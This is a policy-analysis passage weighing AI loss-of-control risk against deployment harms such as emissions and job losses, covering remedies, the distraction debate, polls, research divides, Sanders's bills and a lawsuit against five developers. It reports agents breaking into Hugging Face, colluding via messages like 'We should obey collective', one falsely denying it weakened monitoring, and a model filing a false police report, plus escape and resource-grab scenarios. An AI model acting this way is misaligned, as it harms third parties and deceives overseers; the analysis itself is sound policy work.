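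The attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt that switching off an AI system will be so disruptive. OpenAI quickly withdrew the model mainly responsible and had others to use instead. A firm can depend heavily on AI without depending on any particular model. However, a substitute is less useful if it has the same flaw, and OpenAI soon had to shut down a second model from the same family. The water company could also pay a few operators to stay and practise running the pumps by hand. That would make it easier to switch the AI off, but in most years it would look like a waste of money, and a competitor might not do the same.

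### Ecological damage by a system outside human control

An AI system that escaped human control could do ecological damage if its goal required large amounts of energy, land or metal. Bostrom argued that acquiring resources helps with almost any goal, so the system would not need to be hostile to nature. It would first have to secure computing power that people could not take back, then use it to gain money or influence. With those it could expand power stations, mines and factories, and it might ignore pollution limits that hindered it. Stix and colleagues point out that a system could accumulate resources for some time without causing a disaster, and that people might not know why none had happened yet.

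Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route to loss of control through ordinary markets, in which AI-run businesses buy up the land, energy and raw materials that people need. They quote Andrew Critch, who saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and go extinct as a result, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. This is a personal estimate, and it does not separate out the risk from ecological damage.

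No recorded incident has come close to either route. The agents in the 2026 incidents gained access to computers and data, not to mines or power stations. An escaped system that secretly ran 100 MW of computers for a year would use about 1.05 TWh, including the usual overhead, which is about 1/160 of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

The least plausible step is the move from controlling computers to controlling heavy industry. A system would need robots or willing people to build its power stations, and governments could refuse permits or cut off its electricity. If it overcame these obstacles, people would already have lost control, and the ecological damage would be one consequence among many. Damage from a system that already manages natural resources seems much more likely. Schön and colleagues report that people are starting to use AI in managing fisheries,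 forests and water supplies. A faulty system in charge of a reservoir could dry out a wetland without acquiring any new resources.

### What each remedy would reduce

Few governments have tried the following measures on AI specifically, so the table is based mostly on how each would work.

| Remedy | Loss of control | Emissions | Lost jobs and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Less likely, if the research succeeds | No direct effect | No direct effect |
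| Carbon pricing | No direct effect | Lower | Little effect, unless workers receive the revenue |
| Clean power | No direct effect | Lower from electricity, not from making chips | Little effect |
| Retraining and income support | No effect on sudden loss; mixed effect on gradual loss | Little effect | Less hardship |
| Limits on computing power | Probably less likely, or later | Slower growth | Slower automation |
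| Independent audits | Less likely, if someone acts on the findings | Lower only if auditors also check energy use and regulators act | Little effect |
| A pause in development | Later, and less likely if people use the time well | Slower growth, but existing systems keep running | Slower automation, but existing models can still replace workers |

A carbon price changes the cost of electricity but not how a model behaves. At $100 a tonne, the gas-fired data centre with 100 MW of computers would pay about $37 million a year for its 368,000 tonnes of emissions. That would be a good reason to buy wind power, but it would add only about 4 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour of computing, which would hardly discourage anyone from running an agent that might break into a supplier's network. If the operator moved the agent to a wind-powered data centre, the operator would pay almost no carbon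 price, and the agent would be just as likely to break in.

Alignment research, by contrast, addresses loss of control but not the pollution from powering AI. Even a perfectly obedient agent runs on whatever electricity its owner buys, and alignment gives the owner no new reason to buy clean power.

People disagree about whether alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* replied that corrigibility, broadly a system's support for people's efforts to correct it, would solve the problem. Corrigibility might do so if AI systems warned people about slow losses of influence and helped reverse them. A system that only let its owner switch it off would not help the workers it had replaced, because they would not own it.

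Independent audits could address both concerns at little extra cost, because an inspector already checking whether a model evades its monitors could also measure how much electricity it uses. Schön and colleagues want developers to assess a system's lifetime environmental harm before releasing it, and want independent verification to replace companies' own reports. If the law required every developer to pass the same audits, none would lose customers by taking the time to complete them.

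Such rules would work less well if only some countries adopted them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries gave up economic gains to keep people in charge, the countries whose citizens had the least influence could end up with the most powerful economies. Limits on computing power and a pause have the same weakness. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how much influence people are losing, for instance by tracking AI's share of output and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

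### Remedies that get in each other's way

Safety checks use electricity. If a second model had monitored everything done at AI-focused data centres in 2025, and had needed 5% as much energy as the systems it monitored, it would have used about 8.5 TWh and caused about 3 million tonnes of emissions. These amounts matter, but they are small compared with the electricity use and emissions added by the growth in AI use, and clean power would avoid most of the emissions.

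Saving energy can in turn complicate safety work. Engineers often reduce the energy needed to run a model by storing its internal numbers less precisely or by training a smaller model to imitate it. The new version may behave differently from the one testers examined, so they would need to test it too. It may also run on ordinary computers, which would make it harder to withdraw.

Funding income support with a tax on AI could give governments a reason to favor automation. The paper on token taxes proposes taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, and says governments should pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. The revenue could support people who had lost their jobs, and a higher price for AI might slow both automation and electricity use. But a government that came to depend on this tax would gain from every job that moved from a person to an AI system,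 and would start to resemble the oil states the paper warns about. Giving citizens shares in AI companies might avoid some of this, since the income would belong to them and not to the government, though they would still need the government to protect their property.

More efficient chips cause a sharper conflict. If a developer has a fixed amount of computing to do, chips that need half the energy will halve its electricity use. But if its grid connection is fixed at 100 MW and it has more work than it can handle, it will use the new chips to do twice as much computing with the same emissions. Some of that extra computing may go into training more capable models, which could bring loss of control closer. New clean power can have a similar effect where a shortage of electricity limits how much computing developers can do.

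A cap on total computing would largely resolve this conflict, because efficient chips would then save energy without allowing developers to do more computing. But developers could still find better methods. DeepSeek showed that a developer can get similar performance from much less computing, so a cap that seemed strict when legislators passed it might permit far more capable models a few years later.

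## Whether attention to one concern comes at the other's expense

Critics often call talk about uncontrollable AI a distraction from the harms AI causes now. They argue that attention, money and law-making time are limited, so devoting them to a future machine takeover leaves less for present harms. Some add that such talk helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful. People who worry mainly about catastrophe complain instead that agendas covering every harm leave too little effort for the worst one.

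### The distraction argument

The argument spread in 2023, after leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That June, an editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The reply argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it.

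Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument as explicit premises. These are that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer that discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet. The conclusion is that, if such talk does all this, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.

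They found little support for any of these effects. They think the release of ChatGPT explains both the worry and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives signed the 2023 statement, but so did many academics, politicians and campaigners without the same financial interests. Industries that want to avoid regulation, such as tobacco, have usually played down the dangers of their products.

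This mostly shows that the critics lack evidence, not that they are wrong. The counterexamples are few and come from 2023 and 2024. One of the seven authors was at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because a cigarette company gains nothing from a reputation for deadly products, while an AI company's investors may like to hear that its product could outthink everyone. On the other hand, Nick Clegg made a version of the distraction argument when he was Meta's president of global affairs. Anyone who thinks that talk of doom suits AI companies, a charge that returned to the press in 2026, has to explain why some of their executives reject such talk.

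*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that rich countries' focus on extinction draws capital into the digital economy at the expense of formerly colonised people, and reduces imagined future suffering while ignoring existing suffering. Bender and colleagues had made a similar point about who bears the environmental harm of large English-language models.

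The argument that concern about runaway AI draws attention away from AI's present harms requires the time spent on it to come mainly from time that would have gone to those harms, not just that attention is limited. That could be true of legislators' time, for example, but false of readers' time. Someone who spends ten minutes reading about runaway AI might otherwise have read about data centres or the football results, and the article might even lead them to look up what else AI does.

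### Fears that presume working systems

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argued that researchers, journalists and policymakers too easily assume that AI products work. They studied 283 reported cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology failed and caused harm. In Michigan, for example, a system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of those accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

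"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" borrows two terms from Vinsel, a critic of technology writing. "Criti-hype" is criticism that depends on the hype it criticises, and "wishful worries" are fears that can come true only if the technology works. The paper places the fear of an agent too intelligent to control among the most premature of these worries. It argues that this fear presumes an industry that can already get AI systems to carry out any clearly stated objective, so that the main difficulty is choosing the right one.

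The claim that such concerns are premature is out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown security flaws and worked together for days, which no system could do in 2022. The argument also treats "working" as a single property. That fits the story of a machine that makes paperclips without limit because somebody told it to, but not OpenAI's agents, which were good at breaking into computers and bad at following instructions. People can lose control of a system that is competent at hacking even if it doesn't reliably do what they ask.

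Raji and colleagues' advice about priorities is sounder. They point out that a product that does not work does not belong on the market, so nobody needs to weigh its harms against its benefits. A regulator who required proof that products work could have stopped a fraud detector like Michigan's, and might also stop an agent that ignores its instructions.

Some fears about deployment also depend on AI working well. AI will not replace many workers for long unless it can do their jobs, although employers who wrongly believe it can may still dismiss them. Concern about emissions does not depend on how well AI works, because a data centre can burn just as much gas when the chatbot it runs is useless.

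### The dilution argument

The opposite complaint is that attention to present harms crowds out work on preventing catastrophe. Yudkowsky has complained that modern problems too small to kill everyone derailed the effort to prevent AI from doing so. A researcher who spends a year making a chatbot less biased can't spend that year working out how to control a system smarter than its makers, and solving the first problem may not help with the second. Swoboda and colleagues accept that such trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data might reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent some of the feared catastrophes.

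The complaint is also political. If legislators come to associate "AI safety" with disputes over biased or offensive chatbots, those who dislike rules about such chatbots may reject rules meant to prevent catastrophe too. Developers might fix a visible fault, such as a racist answer, and then feel free to build something more dangerous.

One reply to the dilution argument is that work on ordinary failings also prevents catastrophes. Swoboda and colleagues examine a strong form of this reply, which they call the argument from human frailty. It holds that AI could threaten humanity only with the help of human carelessness, greed or malice, and that people need to do little separate work on machine takeovers because they already have good reasons to reduce these failings. Swoboda and colleagues object that people must study extreme scenarios to know which failings matter most.

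The Hugging Face attack partly supports both sides. Letting a suspicious run continue was an ordinary mistake that stricter procedures could have prevented. But OpenAI's staff also failed to understand the messages agents had left one another, and might have understood them sooner if they had studied how agents could cooperate against their operators.

### Public concern

Distraction is easiest to test in individuals, because researchers can show people a warning and measure whether their other worries change. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe three online experiments they ran in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, 10,800 people in total.

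Some participants saw no headlines. Others saw five headlines with short opening texts, which warned of existential risks, described immediate harms or praised AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The February study measured only capability, the May study only likelihood and impact, and the June study all three.

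The table shows how far the headlines about existential risk moved the ratings.

| Rating | First test | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
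| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May), just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of those tests would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The fall in May is the only hint of distraction. The June study, which had more participants and asked each to rate more statements, found a small rise. Judging by its p-value, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The simple average of the May and June results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly change anyone's priorities even if it were real. After reading the warnings, participants still saw immediate harms as more likely than existential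 ones.

The experiments are good evidence that hearing about runaway AI does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about what happens in newsrooms and parliaments. A participant can give every risk the highest rating, while newspapers have limited space and committees have limited time. If an editor moves a reporter from labour stories to stories about rogue AI, the public may never see the labour stories that reporter would have written. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from being exposed to years of coverage.

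*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, reaches a similar conclusion. It treats the experiments as evidence that attention to one concern does not distract individuals from the other, but considers the effects on public agendas, funding, expertise and regulation unsettled. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around already documented social and environmental harms.

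Hoes and Gilardi name bias, misinformation and job losses among their participants' main concerns, but not energy use or emissions. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested environmental messages on 2,142 Americans. Some read about AI's electricity use and emissions, others read about how AI can save energy, and a control group read neither. All participants then rated AI's likely effects on a scale from −100 to 100.

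The negative text, which dealt only with the environment, lowered ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points and of its effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points. It also raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points. The positive text improved views of AI's environmental effect by about 21 points but did not significantly change views of its effect on humanity. Environmental warnings therefore seem to add to people's unease about AI rather than reduce their concern about its other effects. But the study did not measure concern about loss of control, and a low rating for AI's effect on humanity could reflect many other fears.

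Polls can show whether two worries rise together, but not whether one causes the other to grow or shrink. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports on a July 2026 survey of 3,424 adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago. Quinnipiac University (2026) has tracked expectations about jobs, and YouGov has tracked fear of extinction.

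| Share of Americans | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact | 41% (2025) | 53% (July 2026) |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% (March 2025) | 43% (June 2025) |

All three worries grew. Concern about the environment rose fastest among adults under 30, from 38% to 60%. These increases are hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, though heavy news coverage of AI could have raised all three even if one worry slightly displaced another.

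ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports on an October 2026 poll that asked about several risks of AI. Of those surveyed, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 54% saw a high risk of greater economic inequality. On questions closer to control, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 33% that humans would go extinct. About two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the country.

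Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of both extinction (40% to 24%) and greater inequality (66% to 36%). If one worry displaced the other, the group more afraid of extinction might instead be less concerned about social costs. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), which asked 2,177 adult citizens about technology in general, 58% were very or somewhat concerned about its effect on the environment and 62% about its effect on the job market, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Democrats were again more concerned than Republicans about both the environment (75% to 39%) and extinction (46% to 37%). These group averages cannot show whether the same individuals hold both worries.

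People can also worry about something without making it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June 2026. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked two other issues higher. For most voters, concern about losing control of AI competes more with issues unrelated to AI than with concern about data centres or jobs.

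Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. It recommends talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs, which raise more concern. This strategy for mobilising the public would have campaigners against catastrophe broaden their agenda to serve their original cause. Those who fear that a broader agenda would dilute that cause would ask whether people who joined over jobs would also support work on loss of control.

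### Research

A researcher who takes up one problem usually has to leave another alone, so one concern could more plausibly displace the other in research than in public opinion. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety, two communities that formed around different harms. The 1,775 ethics papers came from two conferences. The 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own.

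One paper distinguishes four ways researchers in one field can treat the other. In radical confrontation, they try to discredit it. In disengagement, they do not discuss its substance. In compartmentalised coexistence, they acknowledge its concerns but keep to their own agenda. In critical bridging, they set out where the fields disagree and look for problems to work on together.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by having GPT-6 Luna, a language model, score each one from 1 to 4 on two measures. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, from never mentioning them (1) to making them its central topic (4). The integration score measures how far a paper combines ideas from both fields, from staying within one (1) to building a joint framework (4). Scores of 1 and 2 count as low.

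| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

Excluding 19 papers whose full text was not online, 95.4% were disengaged from the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. One example of confrontation that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give is Raji and colleagues' argument that fears of losing control assume that the systems work. Safety papers were more likely to coexist with the other field or to bridge the two.

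The two researchers checked the model's scores by rating the 172 papers it had first placed in the three rare modes and 100 randomly chosen disengaged papers. Agreement was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then read the model's explanations wherever the scores differed and changed their own ratings when they found those explanations convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the second set of ratings was no longer independent of the model.

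The count of disengaged papers is therefore more reliable than the counts for the rare modes. If the model was wrong about 3 in every 100 papers it classed as disengaged, about 100 more papers would belong in the rare modes. That would raise their total from 163 to about 264, but more than 92% of all papers would still be disengaged.

"Disengagement" also sounds more hostile than what the scores measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a paper on how image classifiers handle blurred photographs would get the same low scores even if its researchers had refused nothing. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Most of this could be ordinary specialisation, and a comparison with two other neighbouring fields would help to show whether it is unusual.

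Research on deployment costs is largely separate from research on loss of control. Ethics papers contain most of the work on the environment, unequal climate impacts, labour conditions, software that manages employees, and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions. Only safety researchers pay much attention to outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signals, systems that improve themselves, collusion between agents, and written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. The two fields overlap on misuse, on making models easier to interpret, and on the quality of tests.

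Papers that engage closely with the other field tend to do so on questions of values. About a third of the bridging and confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers studies how well models withstand attacks, although a fifth of the disengaged papers do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that dividing the work neatly between fields can leave problems at the boundary unstudied. The political effects of job loss are a likely example, because a labour researcher may study only wages and a control researcher only how models behave.

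Even so, the fact that the two fields work separately does not show that one takes effort from the other. Evidence for that would be researchers who changed subjects, or jobs and conference places that moved between the fields. The similar size of the two collections does not show it either, since the researchers assembled them by different methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also do not recommend bridging the fields everywhere, because a forced compromise could weaken both fields' methods or dilute useful regulation.

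### Funding

The simplest mechanism for the distraction argument is funding, since money a foundation spends on one concern cannot go to the other. However, there is little data on whether this happens. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study, though they think it may be one of the main causes of confrontation between the fields. Swoboda and colleagues mention only that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive money.

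A few grants support that observation. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, Ford gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Over the same period, Ford's annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

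These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding for those groups, but little more. Foundations often decide on grants months before announcing them, and nobody knows what they would have given if fewer people had been talking about extinction. The groups that received the grants are also known mainly for work on discrimination and the power of technology companies, not on emissions. A proper test would follow the same donors for several years and separate money for preventing loss of control from money for studying energy use or jobs.

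Separate budgets may limit competition between the two concerns. Much of the evidence on data centres' electricity use comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which governments fund to study energy. AI companies and donors worried about catastrophe pay for much of the research on controlling AI. If those donors gave less to safety research, the IEA would not receive the difference. Competition is more likely within an organisation that covers both subjects from a fixed budget, such as a government institute with twenty researchers to assign.

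### Legislation

Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts, who assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, so the same officials may have to deal with both concerns. Even after mitigation, the experts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from environmental harm, and likewise from inequality and unemployment. A regulator who accepted these estimates could not justify dropping those risks to make time for others.

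Swoboda and colleagues rely on a few examples to argue that politicians have not been distracted. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came five months after the statement on extinction and still covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but later called that a mistake. He thought the safety and ethics camps had repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts since the order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it is a poor guide to later policy.

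Such examples can easily mislead, as California's AI bills show. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. His reasons included the burden on companies and the bill's failure to cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues cite these decisions as evidence against the distraction argument. In 2025 Newsom did nearly the reverse, signing SB 53 on catastrophic risks and then vetoing the bill on data centres' water use. Neither year is good evidence that the two concerns compete for legislators' time, because the legislature had found time to pass all of these bills.

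The international AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023 fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally focus on global problems, just as climate summits put warming ahead of the loss of local habitats. That reply might justify leaving local job losses to national governments, but it does not apply to data centres' emissions, which are also a global problem.

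According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. It listed cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term security risks. It also accepted that catastrophic risks, though less likely, could not be ruled out. Its immediate concerns centred on crime and security, so a legislature could heed the warning without addressing electricity use or jobs.

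The clearest cases of one concern displacing another come from the drafting of official documents. The International AI Safety Report dropped its chapter on the environment in 2026 and kept the one on loss of control, and the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice removed discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess. In both cases someone had to decide what to leave out, a choice that participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not have to make when rating risks.

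## Campaigns, bills and lawsuits that join the two or keep them apart

Campaigners and lawyers also have to choose which harms to put in a bill or a lawsuit. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, proposed a single bill that dealt with jobs, electricity and human extinction. By September he had proposed separate bills for sharing AI's profits and for banning systems that people cannot control.

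### Senator Sanders's bills

| Bill | Date in 2026 | Harms it gives as reasons | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Introduced 25 March | Lost jobs, surveillance, extinction, electricity use | No new AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and the environment |
| AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Introduced 18 June | Threats to jobs, privacy and mental health | Public ownership of half of the largest AI companies |
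| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced 3 September, unveiled 23 September | Agents escaping control, new bioweapons | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development |

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. Its 16 findings are mostly quotations from technology executives and AI researchers. Six predict or describe plans for AI and robots replacing workers. One is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and six others call for regulation or a pause. Only one mentions a data centre, a site in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

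The moratorium would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws meeting a long list of conditions. These laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public. They would also have to ensure that new data centres create union jobs and do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and that nearby communities can reject them. Sanders announced the policy with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, they said a temporary ban would give the government time to create strong safeguards.

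The halt is best suited to the environmental harm. It would prevent emissions from new gas-fired data centres, although existing ones would keep emitting. The bill also bans upgrades without defining them, so it might stop operators of existing centres from installing more efficient chips. A halt would also slow the growth of computing power for training new models. But it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which used computers OpenAI already had, and it would not help call-centre workers whose employer already has a chatbot that can replace them.

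Sanders may have intended the moratorium mainly as leverage, since it would give companies that wanted to build a reason to accept new safety laws. The long list of conditions for lifting it makes it harder to use that way. If Congress agreed on safety reviews but deadlocked over union wages, it would have to repeal or amend the Act to lift the moratorium.

The bill would also require the energy secretary to publish quarterly figures on each AI data centre's energy and water use, emissions, noise and jobs. A town deciding whether to accept a data centre would then have information that the EU's AI Act does not make public. Congress could pass this requirement without the halt.

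In June, Sen. Bernie Sanders proposed a separate remedy for the economic harms. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* announced a bill that would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. Dividends could support people who lose their jobs, but they would not prevent job losses or change how a model behaves. A government that owned half of a developer might press it to test more carefully or buy cleaner power, but it would also lose money if those changes cut profits.

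The superintelligence bill, which Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, is about control. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the July attack and quotes some of the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective". It also warns that people have used AI to create new viruses. Neither the announcement nor the official summary of the bill mentions jobs, electricity or data centres.

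The summary of Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition also covers systems that people could easily modify to do so, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "matches" makes this broader than the usual meaning, which is AI far beyond human ability. Public models can already complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, so the legality of existing models could depend on how many domains count as "a broad range".

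Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, the ban would cover the OpenAI agent that falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring.

Under the bill, developers would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work and would need its approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would also monitor advanced systems throughout their development, which might have helped prevent the Hugging Face attack. Approval before release would have come too late, because the agents carried out the attack during a test. The bill would do less about the social and ecological harms of deployment. Casar said it would not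 pause all AI systems, so companies could keep building gas-fired data centres for permitted models and selling those models to employers who want to cut staff.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, had endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won back control of Congress in November. Any bills the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse in early January 2027, so Sanders will have to reintroduce all of these proposals, and President Trump could veto any that pass.

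Other lawmakers have asked for much less. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House. The bill would direct a federal standards agency to publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, compared the two proposals.

### The lawsuit against five developers

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, asking a judge to stop these leading developers from building more capable systems. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. In September the Alliance had declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban because it wanted a more measured approach, according to Roll Call.

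Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, such as an AI model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs then turn to cyberattacks, bioweapons and human extinction, relying heavily on the developers' own words. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated about a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

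California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To show that a practice is unlawful, plaintiffs have to identify another law that it breaks. According to the website Bot Mutiny, in *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs challenge five practices:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
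- developing AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also call the conduct a public nuisance, which broadly means an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public safety.

None of the five practices concerns jobs or energy, perhaps for legal reasons. Breaking into a computer is usually a crime, but employers can generally replace workers with software legally, and a power station can emit carbon dioxide within its permits. Pollution can be a public nuisance, but in 2011 the US Supreme Court rejected a federal nuisance claim over power companies' carbon emissions because Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency the job of regulating those emissions.

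Public Citizen works on both concerns outside this case. Its *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks in its title, and the group's climate pages include a separate article on how competition between AI companies harms the planet.

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems and from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into such systems. Such an order would restrict future systems more than the existing ones behind the incidents in the complaint. A judge would have to decide what "more capable" means, since a new model might be better at mathematics but no better at hacking. The companies could still open data centres to run their current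 models.

Before the judge considers any of this, the plaintiffs will probably have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by accepting that an organisation can qualify if it spends staff time countering a threat to its mission. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the claims.

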